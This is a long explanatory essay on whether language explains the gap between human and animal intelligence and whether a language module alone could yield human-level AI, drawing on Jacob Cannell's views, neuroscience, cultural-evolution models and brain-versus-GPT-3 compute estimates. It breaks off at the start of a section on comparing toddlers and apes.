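# Does a language module explain the gap between human and animal intelligence, and would one be enough for human-level AI?

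## The claim and the two questions inside it

Language is one of the oldest proposed explanations for the gap between human intelligence and that of other animals. The proposal drew new interest when large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write fluent prose. If language made the human mind, perhaps a machine that has mastered language already has most of a mind. In September 2022 the AI writer Jacob Cannell published an essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, on how to build and test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. In a comment on the essay, he discussed both the claim about humans and the claim about machines, and treated them differently.

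Cannell called LLMs like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, "artificial linguistic cortices", counterparts of the brain areas that handle language. He saw them as tools a brain could use, not as agents that use language. He imagined that a "true" AGI would grow its own linguistic cortex through active learning in a social environment, roughly as a child does. It would be "much more than just that one module", he wrote, "even if that particular module is the key enabler for human-like intelligence" as opposed to the animal kind. He also allowed that engineers might instead build specialised modules first, such as GPT-3, and gradually join them up.

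In one footnote to the essay, Cannell estimates that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 5,000 years of human experience, but he still compares the model to a small, impaired linguistic cortex that is very old and very well read. In another, he calls rapid language learning the human "super-power". So he thought language might be what sets people apart, but also that a machine with little besides language was far from being a person.

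These two opinions are compatible because they answer different questions, though they often turn up on opposite sides of an argument. The *enabling claim* is that language turned an ape-like mind into a human one, given everything else that mind already had. The *sufficiency claim* is that a language system without the other parts of a mind amounts to human-level intelligence. Cannell entertained the enabling claim and denied the sufficiency claim. Similarly, a spark can explain why one barn burned and another with the same dry hay and air did not, even though a spark over bare concrete just goes out.

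The phrase "given everything else" matters because an ape can already see, remember, plan a little and want things. Even if adding language to those abilities made the difference, we couldn't infer what language would do without them. Conversely, if the human advantage came mainly from having more neurons, the enabling claim would be false, but a language system might still be enough in a machine. Evidence for one claim therefore can't simply be applied to the other.

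### What the terms mean

A module is a part of a mind or network that does one kind of work and that an injury or an experimenter can disable with limited effect on the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the term famous with a 1983 book and held that modules are innate. Evolutionary psychologists later adopted a looser definition and argued that modules make up far more of the mind than Fodor allowed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Others, including the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, treated innateness as a separate question, since a brain might start with a few biases and develop modules through experience.

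This matters for reading Cannell, who regards the brain as a "universal learning machine", a general system that learns most of its skills. A learned language module fits that view well, but one that evolution installed ready-made would not. The essay describes a brain with thousands of generic circuits that experience wires together. For example, it says that circuits that would have processed vision can come to support echolocation when the usual visual input is missing.

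Experiments on artificial networks now show directly that learning can produce modules nobody designed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six LLMs 46 short tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of near-identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron mattered to a task, the researchers multiplied the change in its activity between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They then overwrote the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with the values from the other version of the problem, and measured the damage on all the other tasks. Overwriting the neurons for a language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks outside language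 by less than 0.5%.

The modules are only partly separate, and the language module is the most distinct. Disabling social-reasoning neurons lowered performance by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks in other domains. Even within a domain, the top neurons for two tasks overlapped by only about 13% on average, compared with 3% across domains.

The human counterpart is the language network, the connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal cortex, that handle word meanings and sentence structure. Forum writers call it the "linguistic cortex". Researchers find it by scanning people while they read or listen to language, scanning them again during a control task that makes similar demands on the senses, and looking for areas that respond more to the language (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*). The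 same areas respond to speech, writing and signing, in both production and comprehension. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko said her group had scanned about 1,400 people and found the same general layout in all of them. All the tissue together would be about the size of a strawberry. The network stores the links between words and meanings and the rules for combining words. People learn these when they learn a language, whatever evolution contributed to the network's location.

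*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites two criticisms of this account. Murphy and Woolnough object that the work relies too heavily on functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Forkel and Hagoort doubt that knowing the patterns of a language can be separated at all from using it. If Forkel and Hagoort are right, the sufficiency claim is hard even to state, because there is no clearly separate language system to ask about.

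An LLM is a neural network that first learns to predict text. Developers now usually train it further on images, code and tasks. Predicting text can itself require reasoning. Han and colleagues give the example of guessing the next word near the end of a detective novel, where a model may have to rule out suspects, work out motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through a window. The six models they studied, released in 2024 and 2025, had reasoning neurons largely distinct from their language neurons. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, showed only the broad split between language and the rest. Cannell's description may therefore be out of date. GPT-3 might have been close to a bare linguistic cortex (Han and colleagues did not test it), but later LLMs contain something like one along with other machinery. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026)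 still describes language models in roughly Cannell's way, as models of the language network, which is only part of the mind. That description is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, since an LLM may be the best available model of one brain system and still contain more than that system does.

This exposes an ambiguity in the sufficiency claim. "A language system" can mean a system that performs only language functions or one that learned only from text. Cannell's remark about "that one module" concerns the first. If an LLM trained only on text reached human level, and had developed separate reasoning and planning modules during training, his denial that a language module is enough would still stand. His forecasting would look worse, because the essay also said the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was unlikely to scale to AGI in its 2022 form.

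The definition of the last term, AGI, determines how much a language system would have to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of ability testing, and splits intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, one of which is reading and writing. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. Stronger models have since replaced it, but its scores are a good illustration of how a system could do well on language and still fall short of AGI. The equal weights are a choice, though, and several of the other nine abilities also involve language, especially general knowledge.

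Judgments of GPT-4 vary with the standard used. Hendrycks and colleagues put it at 27%. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Bubeck and colleagues had argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence because it could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Their view is closer to the sufficiency claim, at least in the text-trained sense. Definitions built on human ability tests also leave out autonomous agency, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). That omission matters here because Cannell's first complaint about LLMs was that they are not agents.

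### What would count for and against each claim

Language could explain the gap between human and animal intelligence in more than one way. It lets people pass on what they know, so knowledge and skills build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent, which researchers call cumulative culture. It might also change how individuals think, if people think in words. Cannell leans towards the first explanation. He writes in the essay that a genius such as John von Neumann, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but more likely a farmer or a nobody.

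Fedorenko and colleagues also accept that language transformed human culture, and they call it a powerful tool for transmitting knowledge. But they think language reflects the sophistication of human thinking rather than giving rise to it. Their paper is the best-known recent case against thinking in words, and it does not challenge the transmission version of the enabling claim. It makes no strong claims about how language evolved, because brains do not fossilise.

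The enabling claim gains support if apes have most human mental capacities and fall short mainly where language would help, or if people who grow up without language lack some distinctively human abilities and gain them once they learn one. It loses support if people without language have those abilities in full, without having picked them up from speakers around them, or if a difference that arose before language, such as brain size or a stronger urge to copy others, explains the gap.

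People most often misread this evidence by confusing whether someone needs language to develop an ability with whether they need it to use that ability later. If a stroke destroys an adult's language and the patient can still do algebra, that refutes the idea that adults need language to do algebra. The patient may still have needed language to learn algebra as a child. Fedorenko and colleagues make the same distinction. They find no unequivocal evidence that any form of thinking requires language in mature brains, and describe the evidence about development as complex and controversial.

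The tests are fairly clear for adults. Fedorenko and colleagues ask whether a form of thought can survive without language, and whether intact language guarantees that form of thought. If it can survive and intact language doesn't guarantee it, the result is a double dissociation, in which each can be lost while the other is spared. A 2021 paper, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, uses combining concepts as the test. If people can combine individual concepts into new thoughts without language, language is not necessary for forming those thoughts. As the title implies, activity in a brain area during a task doesn't show that the task requires that area.

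Correlations are harder to interpret. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report that people with worse aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests. This may be because those tests draw on inner speech, or because larger injuries damage more systems. The philosopher Guy Dove took a middle position when he told The New York Times (2024) that people can think without language, but that language can enhance their thinking, as when someone thinks about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it. To refute this view, one would have to show that patients without language reason as well as they did before their injury, not only that they reason adequately.

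The sufficiency claim is easier to challenge. One mind with intact language that cannot plan, or cannot remember what happened yesterday, shows that having language does not guarantee other mental abilities. Supporting the claim would require a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work and contains nothing beyond language. A machine trained on text that can do this work is weaker support until someone has examined its internals to see what else it learned.

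Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Theoretical arguments can narrow down which differences could have produced so large a gap, but they cannot settle which one did. Comparisons with other animals can show how much of the human mind was possible without language. Brain damage and brain scans in adults can show whether thought and language are separable once the mind has developed. People who grew up with little or no language provide the closest thing to a direct test of the enabling claim within a lifetime, though many of them also lacked schooling and company, which complicates the test. Comparisons of LLMs with brains can show whether "linguistic cortex" accurately describes an LLM. Systems built from LLMs can show what else a machine needs before it can do the range of work a person does. Experiments with agents that learn alongside others can show whether language, or social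 learning more broadly, makes an otherwise animal-like learner more capable, as the enabling claim predicts.

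## Theoretical arguments about what made humans different

Cannell's version of the enabling claim is part of a theory of the whole brain that he published in 2015 as *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that evolution supplied the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies almost everything else. On this view, language is one of many skills that a general learner can pick up. The theory still has to explain why only one species started talking and went on to build telescopes if mice, elephants and chimpanzees also have general learners in their heads.

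He argues that the human brain is a standard mammal brain that grew large enough to make language possible, and that culture then produced most of the difference between humans and other animals.

### From a shared brain plan to culture

A mouse brain has all the main parts of a human brain, including the neocortex, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia. Cannell takes this as evidence that, long before there were people, evolution had found a brain design that could grow very large. He thinks our ancestors split from the other apes too recently for evolution to have added a major new component, and that it mostly changed settings, such as how large the brain grows and how long it goes on learning.

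The size of the genome supports him. In a brain of 1,000 neurons or fewer, the genome can specify every connection. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, while the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits. That makes more than 10,000 synapses for every bit, even if the genome did nothing except describe the brain. Genes therefore have to give rules for growing large areas, and experience has to fill in most of the detail. But genes could still specify some details that matter. A few thousand bits that made infants attend to voices, for example, would take up a tiny share of the genome and could change what a brain learns.

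Cannell compares brains of different sizes using the formula P = C × T, where C is the number of operations a brain performs per step and T is the number of steps in its training. He treats P as the best simple predictor of how capable a brain or artificial network will become. He roughly estimates that humans have about ten times the P of chimpanzees. A brain three times as large and a learning period twice as long account for a factor of six, and he attributes the rest to small changes in design.

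Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, also explain human uniqueness mainly by scale. They attribute it to a genetic increase in how much information the whole brain can handle and pass between its systems, including those for memory and learning. They argue that theories crediting humans with a special ability in one domain have failed to separate that ability from this general increase. A difference in amount can look like a difference in kind. For example, recognising the pattern ABAB requires holding at least four items in memory, so an animal that can hold only three will always miss it. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, greater capacity made language possible but also directly improved much else, and the enabling claim gives language too much credit.

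One archaeological finding suggests that people had the mental ability long before they did most of what they now do with it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that the sign sequences left by the first hunter-gatherers in Central Europe required about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. This measure is an upper limit on what the signs could have conveyed, so it can't establish that they recorded anything like language. But the finding is consistent with the idea that accumulated knowledge, more than further changes to the brain, explains how human life has changed in the 40,000 years since.

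Some evidence also counts against the idea that only size changed. Researchers implanted human glial progenitor cells, which develop into support cells of the brain, in mice. The animals' synapses became more adaptable, and they did better on several learning tasks, so human brain cells may be somewhat better at learning as well as more numerous. When another forum member raised the experiment, Cannell said he would not have predicted the result. He suspected that the human cells used more energy, which might be worthwhile in a large brain but not in a small one.

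Cannell argues that a brain can develop language only once it has capacity to spare. Seeing, moving and keeping a body alive are already very demanding, so animal brains have little capacity left for inventing a system of communication. As early humans' brains grew, people became able both to stumble on useful techniques and to explain them to relatives, so techniques began to outlive their inventors. Better learners then had more to gain, so natural selection favoured larger brains and longer childhoods, which in turn made it easier to pass techniques on. Cannell compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction and describes it as a feedback loop more than a simple cause and effect. So even on his account, language kept changing the brain that had produced it, rather than being added to an otherwise finished ape brain.

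Culture then increased the knowledge available to each learner. Cannell describes this as a change from order 1 to order N×T, where N is the number of people and T is time. An animal learns mainly from its own life, so the experience it can use stays about the same no matter how many of its kind lived before it. A person can also use what many others learned over many generations.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people stay in contact for 2,000 years. Together they have 2 million person-years of experience, 50,000 times what one person gets in a 40-year life. Most of that experience is repetitive, but Cannell's argument doesn't depend on all of it being useful. If useful knowledge grew only with the square root of experience, a learner could still draw on more than 200 times what one person would learn alone.

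Cannell estimates that a brain receives about 10¹⁶ bits from the senses by the age of 30, and that the experience of the whole of civilisation comes to 10²⁷ bits. The second figure is 10¹¹ times the first, and roughly that many people have ever lived, so it amounts to the sum of everyone's experience. The formula is therefore not a claim about how much each person takes in. Cannell estimates that a person processes only about 3 billion words by 30, including inner speech, or some 6×10¹⁰ bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of one person's input. If language multiplied human knowledge, it did so because other people had already sorted through their experience and passed on the useful parts.

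*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search, which fits this better than the image of a growing dataset. The search runs on many brains in parallel and continues when any of them dies. An idea spreads when each person who holds it passes it on to more than one other person on average. The search can make progress that nobody understands. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that chains of participants in laboratory experiments have improved a design over successive "generations" just by copying the more successful solutions, without an accurate idea of why the improvements worked. A society's thinking also involves more than talking. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, write that cultural evolution also produces political, legal and scientific institutions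 that help groups make better decisions.

### Why accurate copying matters

A stock of knowledge grows only if people pass it on faster than they lose it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* uses the term "transmission fidelity" for how well information survives social learning. Small differences in fidelity have large effects because losses compound over generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation correctly learns 90% of what the previous one knew. After 20 generations, about 12% of the original knowledge survives (0.9²⁰), compared with about 82% at 99% fidelity (0.99²⁰).

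The same assumption implies a limit on how much a culture can know. If every generation adds one unit of new knowledge and keeps a fraction *f* of the old, the total levels off at 1/(1−*f*), which is 10 units at 90% fidelity and 100 units at 99%. The N×T formula therefore holds only while losses are small. With poor copying, a culture soon loses knowledge as fast as it gains it, and more time adds nothing. The enabling claim could plausibly hold even if language makes no individual cleverer, because language would only have to raise fidelity from fairly good to very good.

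Simulations suggest that extensive social learning is hard to evolve when it is initially rare. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, researchers modelled populations in which brain size and reliance on social learning could both evolve. When social learning was already widespread, larger brains and more social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. When most individuals initially learned alone, which the researchers consider more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. They caution that they biased the model against social learning and may have exaggerated the result. The pattern matches earlier models with a "fitness valley", in which a little social learning reduces fitness but a lot greatly increases it.

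A species would need some way across that valley, and language may not have been the first. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists shared attention, an understanding of other minds, social tolerance and language among the early improvements to fidelity, and deliberate teaching and simplified steps among the later ones. The laboratory chains, in which people passed on methods for making paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand-axes, did better with teaching or language, and also in larger or partially connected groups. Every participant grew up with a language, so these experiments can show that talking helps, but not what would have happened among early humans without language.

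*The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and suggests that language may have been a product of cumulative culture before it became a cause of more. It argues that as our ancestors took up a way of foraging that made them depend on one another, selection favoured individuals who could pass on and pick up knowledge efficiently. Advanced thinking evolved as a result, and language may have emerged the same way. The claim that language enabled cumulative culture could still hold in a weaker form, in which language greatly sped up a process already under way. Even that would be wrong if the process would have gone nearly as far with pointing, demonstration and imitation alone.

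### Evolved modularity and a compromise

Evolved modularity is nearly the opposite view of the brain. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who popularised it, called the mind "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each of which solves a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces or choosing mates. Steven Pinker defended a similar view in his book *How the Mind Works*. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists the proposed programs, including innate algorithms for language, vision, physics, biology and social relations.

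A purpose-built language program is consistent with the enabling claim. Humans would have the program and apes would not, and the rest of the mind could be much the same in both. But such a program would contradict Cannell's explanation of how people came to have language, and his confidence that a general learner can acquire it.

Cannell's favourite evidence comes from rewired brains. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. People have also learned to see crudely with a device that stimulates the tongue. Neither result should have been possible if the cortex depended on intricate inborn circuits for each sense.

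Critics on the forum where Cannell published the essay pointed out that brain areas sit in much the same places in different people, and even in different species. They also noted that an injury can take away a specific ability, such as recognising faces, and that the ability often doesn't fully return. Cannell replied that an area may become visual simply because signals from the eyes arrive there, and that damaging a circuit also destroys whatever it has learned. These are good replies, but they show only that the observations fit both theories. The ferrets' imperfect sight also fits both, because it could be due to either missing inborn preparation or crude surgery.

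The ferrets may also be weaker evidence against evolved modularity than Cannell thinks. Fodor listed fixed neural architecture among the properties he expected modules to have. According to *The modular mind and psychiatry*, evolutionary psychologists, including Pinker, have criticised that list as biologically implausible. A supporter of evolved modularity who never believed in fixed locations can accept that an ability sometimes develops in an unusual place. It is harder for that supporter to explain how genes could build the same intricate program out of tissue that normally does something else.

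General learning rules exist. *Darwin in Mind* gives the example of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a formula in which an animal adjusts its expectations in proportion to how wrong they were. The rule has explained the results of hundreds of experiments, including ones on foraging in honeybees, avoidance learning in goldfish and inference in humans. This is strong evidence that the mind doesn't consist entirely of specialised programs. But a general learner can't by itself explain what made humans different, because goldfish have one too. Cannell therefore needs scale and culture to explain the difference.

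LLMs learned grammar through a general learning method with no built-in language program, so language does not require one. It is less certain whether children learn without one, because they learn from far less language. GPT-3 was trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of one to six billion by adulthood. The comparison can't show whether children manage with about a hundredth as much, or less, because they have a better general learning method, more sights and actions to connect words to, or some inborn help with language.

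Byrnes applies the two theories to different parts of the brain. He would look mainly for large-scale learning in the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum, thalamus and cerebellum. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, he would look for many small circuits that the genome specifies directly, such as a group of cells that governs hunger. These older regions also calculate the rewards that steer the learning. Their detectors can be very crude. The human brainstem may have an inborn "face detector" that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and mice have a detector for approaching birds that responds to an expanding dark blob overhead.

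Cannell agrees with much of this and has proposed a way for such circuits to guide learning. When a crude inborn detector fires at the same time as a far better one that the cortex has learned, the brain can use the coincidence to connect its inborn reactions to the learned concept. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much the inborn drives include. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive for social status, while Cannell thinks infants learn to seek it because they discover that their parents' hidden beliefs control much of what happens to them.

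This disagreement matters for the enabling claim. If Byrnes is right, humans and apes could have nearly the same learning machinery and still learn very different things, because human infants find different things rewarding. A somewhat stronger interest in voices, faces or copying others might be why a child learns to talk. Language would then result from a small change in what infants find rewarding. This explanation fits Cannell's view less well, since he traces most human motives to general curiosity and a general drive to keep one's options open.

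### Could more scale produce a new way of reasoning?

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, accepted Cannell's account of the brain as a simple, general learning system but rejected his conclusion. Ruthenis replied that what matters is what such a system learns, which includes methods of thinking as well as facts. A larger brain has room for more sophisticated methods. With the right combination of scale, training and data, the system may learn a single method of general reasoning that it can apply to almost anything. On this view, a human child acquires general reasoning and an ape never does, even though evolution added no new part to the human brain.

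Ruthenis argued that the human advantage can't just be a larger memory, because someone who learns to add does not memorise the sum of every pair of numbers. Cannell answered that most people memorise a small table of single-digit sums and a short procedure for applying it to longer numbers, while a few learn quicker tricks. Cannell thus grants that brains learn procedures as well as facts, but the procedures are fairly ordinary, and people learn most of them, such as carrying the one, from their culture.

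Cannell and Ruthenis mean different things by general intelligence. Cannell applies the term to any learner that could in principle learn anything, which he thinks includes many animals. He points to problem-solving in elephants, whales and some birds, whose large brains evolved separately from ours. He thinks humans crossed a threshold when culture began to accumulate, and that this can happen only once. Ruthenis reserves the term for a particular ability that a learner either has or lacks, which implies that a machine could gain it quite suddenly. If Cannell is right, a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal. Ruthenis's view leaves that case open, because the outcome depends on which experiences a brain needs to find the general method.

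Experiments on LLMs lend some support to the first part of Ruthenis's argument. Han and colleagues found a finer division of labour in recent models, but not in GPT-2, which suggests that more scale and better training can lead networks to develop new internal mechanisms. But even similar tasks relied on mostly different neurons, which doesn't look much like one method that handles everything. The networks could equally be developing a growing collection of separate skills.

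If Ruthenis is right, the enabling claim depends on what triggers the discovery of general reasoning. Language might be the trigger, because sentences show a child how other people connect ideas. The enabling claim would then hold, and a machine trained on text could discover general reasoning from that text. That would also support the sufficiency claim for text-trained machines. Alternatively, brain size might be enough to trigger the discovery, and language would follow as one of the first uses of general reasoning.

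*A model of intelligence* supports a similar view with different evidence. People are good at mathematics, philosophy and long-range planning, none of which evolution selected for. The essay proposes that a few core abilities explain all of these: combining concepts in new ways, reasoning at different levels of abstraction, and imagining situations in detail. It calls combining concepts the foundation of both language and thought. For example, someone who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", immediately understands "You think that I dax too much". Language displays this ability clearly, but that doesn't show that language creates it. An ape might lack language because it can't combine concepts freely, or it might be unable to combine them because it lacks language.

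Other members of the forum questioned Cannell's claim that culture was a one-time change, because people can pass on only what they can put into words or demonstrate. A great engineer's intuition, for example, is mostly lost when the engineer dies. Machines that could copy a whole mind would lose nothing in transmission. In the illustration above, they would have a fidelity of 1, and their knowledge would have no ceiling. Cannell replied that bigger brains bring new skills without changing how the supply of knowledge grows. That is a fair answer about bigger brains, but it doesn't address copying.

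### Why only one species talks

Alex Zhu, another writer on AI, offered a different explanation of why language is so rare. Language may not be especially hard to evolve, but the first species to master it gains such an advantage that it comes to dominate the planet before any other species can catch up. Humans went from modern behaviour to farming within about 50,000 years, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. Any species that wonders why it alone can talk would therefore be the one that mastered language first, so we can infer very little about how hard language was to evolve from the fact that only humans have it.

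Zhu had several reasons to think that an ordinary animal brain comes close to being able to learn language. Chimpanzees, gorillas and a parrot have learned simple symbols from human trainers, although evolution never prepared them to do so. GPT-2 had learned many of the intricacies of English with a general learning method. And John von Neumann's genes were very close to anyone else's, yet his mind seemed to his colleagues almost like that of another species, so small biological changes can evidently produce mental differences that feel enormous.

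A commenter objected that Zhu's argument may explain why there is only one dominant species, but not why so few animals have a little language. Most birds have brains too small ever to threaten human dominance, so the argument gives no reason why some of them couldn't evolve, say, 1% of human language and stay there for millions of years. Zhu's best guess was that any species with a little language quickly goes on to master it. The commenter thought this was clearly false, since most species could never get that far. *A model of intelligence* makes the same observation about abilities generally. If human intelligence were a bundle of many small abilities, some other animal should have most of them and be half as good as humans at learning a language.

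A better reply may be that a species can copy knowledge more accurately and still gain almost nothing that lasts. If knowledge passes through 20 learners at 50% fidelity, about one part in a million survives. At 70% fidelity, less than 0.1% survives. The commenter mentioned a version of this argument from the biologist Kevin Laland's book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*, along with a related point about teaching, which some ants do and many apes do not. Clever pupils are easier to teach, but they are also more likely to work things out by themselves, so teaching doesn't simply become more worthwhile as a species gets smarter.

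If a partial language is of little use, few animals should have one. This preserves Zhu's conclusion that language needn't require an elaborate new brain design, but for a different reason. Language is rare because its early stages bring little benefit, and the idea that one species shut out its competitors is barely needed. However, a few dozen calls that coordinate a hunt or warn of a particular danger would be useful immediately, even if they didn't help later generations. The copying argument therefore explains why animals rarely build up knowledge, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why they rarely say more to each other.

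Zhu also mentioned that a species may need a certain level of general intelligence before it can learn language, which is close to Cannell's position, or that language may require unusual trust. Speaking takes almost no effort, so lying is easy, and listeners who can't trust speakers do better to ignore them. Laland's proposal that language began in teaching relatives would ease that problem, because parents have little reason to mislead their children. If trust was the main obstacle, the decisive difference between humans and other apes was social, and language followed from it.

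### Counting operations in the language areas and in GPT-3

Cannell and Byrnes also tried to compare brains and LLMs numerically. Cannell expected LLMs and the brain's language areas to need similar resources because he thinks they perform mostly the same computations, a claim that Byrnes disputes. The exchange began with Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is about how much computing power it would take to run an AGI as good at science as von Neumann. All the figures are rough, and most could be wrong by a factor of ten.

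Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many operations as the brain for roughly equivalent work. The brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so it performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second if every signal counts as one operation. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of linguistic and conceptual work that GPT-3 does, and that a thought lasts about 0.3 seconds. Using the higher figure, one thought requires 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3×10¹² operations. He treated a thought as roughly equivalent to one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which he put at 3×10¹¹ operations together.

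Cannell revised both sides of the comparison. With the lower figure for the brain, a thought takes only 3×10¹¹ operations. GPT-3 has nearly 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learned, and he counted about two operations per parameter per pass. Two passes take 2 × 2 × 2×10¹¹ = 8×10¹¹ operations. That is within the brain's range of 3×10¹¹ to 3×10¹², so he called the result a tie within the uncertainty.

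Over about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) of training, the brain's language areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² operations, at a rate of 10¹² to 10¹³ per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ operations, which is 30 to 300 times as many. Cannell explained the difference as a tradeoff between network size and training data. A designer can use a given amount of computing for a larger network or for more training text, and larger networks learn more from each example. A tenth of the brain's synapses would be about 10¹³, more than 50 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. Synapses are fairly easy for a child to add and words are harder to get, whereas AI developers had plenty of text but were short of fast memory.

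All of this counts only the signals that synapses pass on, which Cannell calls sparse operations. Graphics processors, the chips that run most LLMs, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, including zeros, so a missing or silent connection takes as much computation as an active one. Cannell estimated that a dense imitation of the brain would need 10¹⁵ connections, most of them zeros, updated 100 times per second, or 10¹⁷ operations per second. His earlier estimate, from 2022, was 10¹⁶. Applying the same one-tenth share and the same durations to each figure gives the following totals.

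| Way of counting | Whole brain, operations per second | Training the language areas (10⁹ seconds) | Running them for 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, low | 10¹³ | 10²¹ | 3×10¹¹ |
| Sparse, high | 10¹⁴ | 10²² | 3×10¹² |
| Dense, 2022 estimate | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 3×10¹⁴ |
| Dense, 2023 estimate | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ | 3×10¹⁵ |
| GPT-3 | – | 3×10²³ | 8×10¹¹ |

With dense counting, training the language areas takes 3 to 30 times as many operations as training GPT-3, whereas with sparse counting it took far fewer. Running them takes roughly 400 to 4,000 times as many operations as running GPT-3, whereas the sparse counts were about equal. GPT-3's own figures don't change, because it uses all its parameters at every step. The sparse figures are appropriate for estimating how much signalling the brain does, and the dense ones for estimating what it would take to imitate that wiring on ordinary graphics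 processors.

Byrnes doubts that anyone would need to imitate the brain's wiring. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can get the same answer far more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, engineers who understood how the brain learns could implement the method in whatever way suits their chips. Byrnes guesses that this might reduce the computation needed by a further factor of 100, but says he is giving no justification for the number.

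They also disagreed about memory. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, despite its 10¹⁴ synapses. Cannell objected that a brain compressed to that size would need far more computation to run, and that people are too capable to be storing so much less than an LLM. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. But he thought people outperform AI chiefly when they don't know how to do something and have to figure it out, and he didn't accept that human ability depends mainly on stored knowledge. If he is right, an LLM could match the language areas in both knowledge and operations and still lack the ability to figure things out, which is what makes a scientist useful.

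Even perfectly accurate operation counts couldn't show that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas work the same way. Byrnes asks us to imagine that the visual cortex is exactly a convolutional network, which reuses the same feature detectors across an image, but that scientists have invented only a plainer kind of network. They would find similar features at similar stages in both, and might wrongly conclude that the brain uses the plainer design. The main clue to their mistake would be that the brain learned from far fewer examples. The brain's language areas also learn from far fewer examples than LLMs do, and showing that the two work alike would take evidence other than an operation count.

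Brains and AI also differ in how much computation training takes relative to use. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the corresponding ratio in AI is several hundred million. He has no firm explanation for the difference. One proposal is that a brain with so many synapses would ideally train for millions of years, but other causes of death kept our ancestors' lives far shorter. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer and that the learning methods probably differ as well.

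A mind also requires more than computing operations. Open Philanthropy, in presenting Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power, warns that hardware capable of running a system isn't enough, because someone also has to train the system and find suitable data. Cannell wrote that scaling up GPT-3 alone would bring us no closer to AGI than scaling up the linguistic cortex alone. He later judged GPT-4 at least as capable as an isolated human linguistic cortex, but still short of the parts that plan and search for solutions.

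The calculation is even less informative about the enabling claim. Cannell estimates that chimpanzees have about a tenth of the human total of lifetime computation. A tenth of a chimpanzee's brain would therefore come within a factor of ten or so of the human language areas. The different ways of counting change the human figure by a factor of 10,000, so the estimates are too coarse to distinguish a brain capable of language from one that isn't.

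## Comparisons of humans with other animals

Researchers can test the enabling claim more directly by giving apes and people the same problems and seeing where the apes fall behind. They usually compare apes with young children, who haven't been to school and have absorbed little of their culture. But most children old enough to sit through the tests can already talk.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

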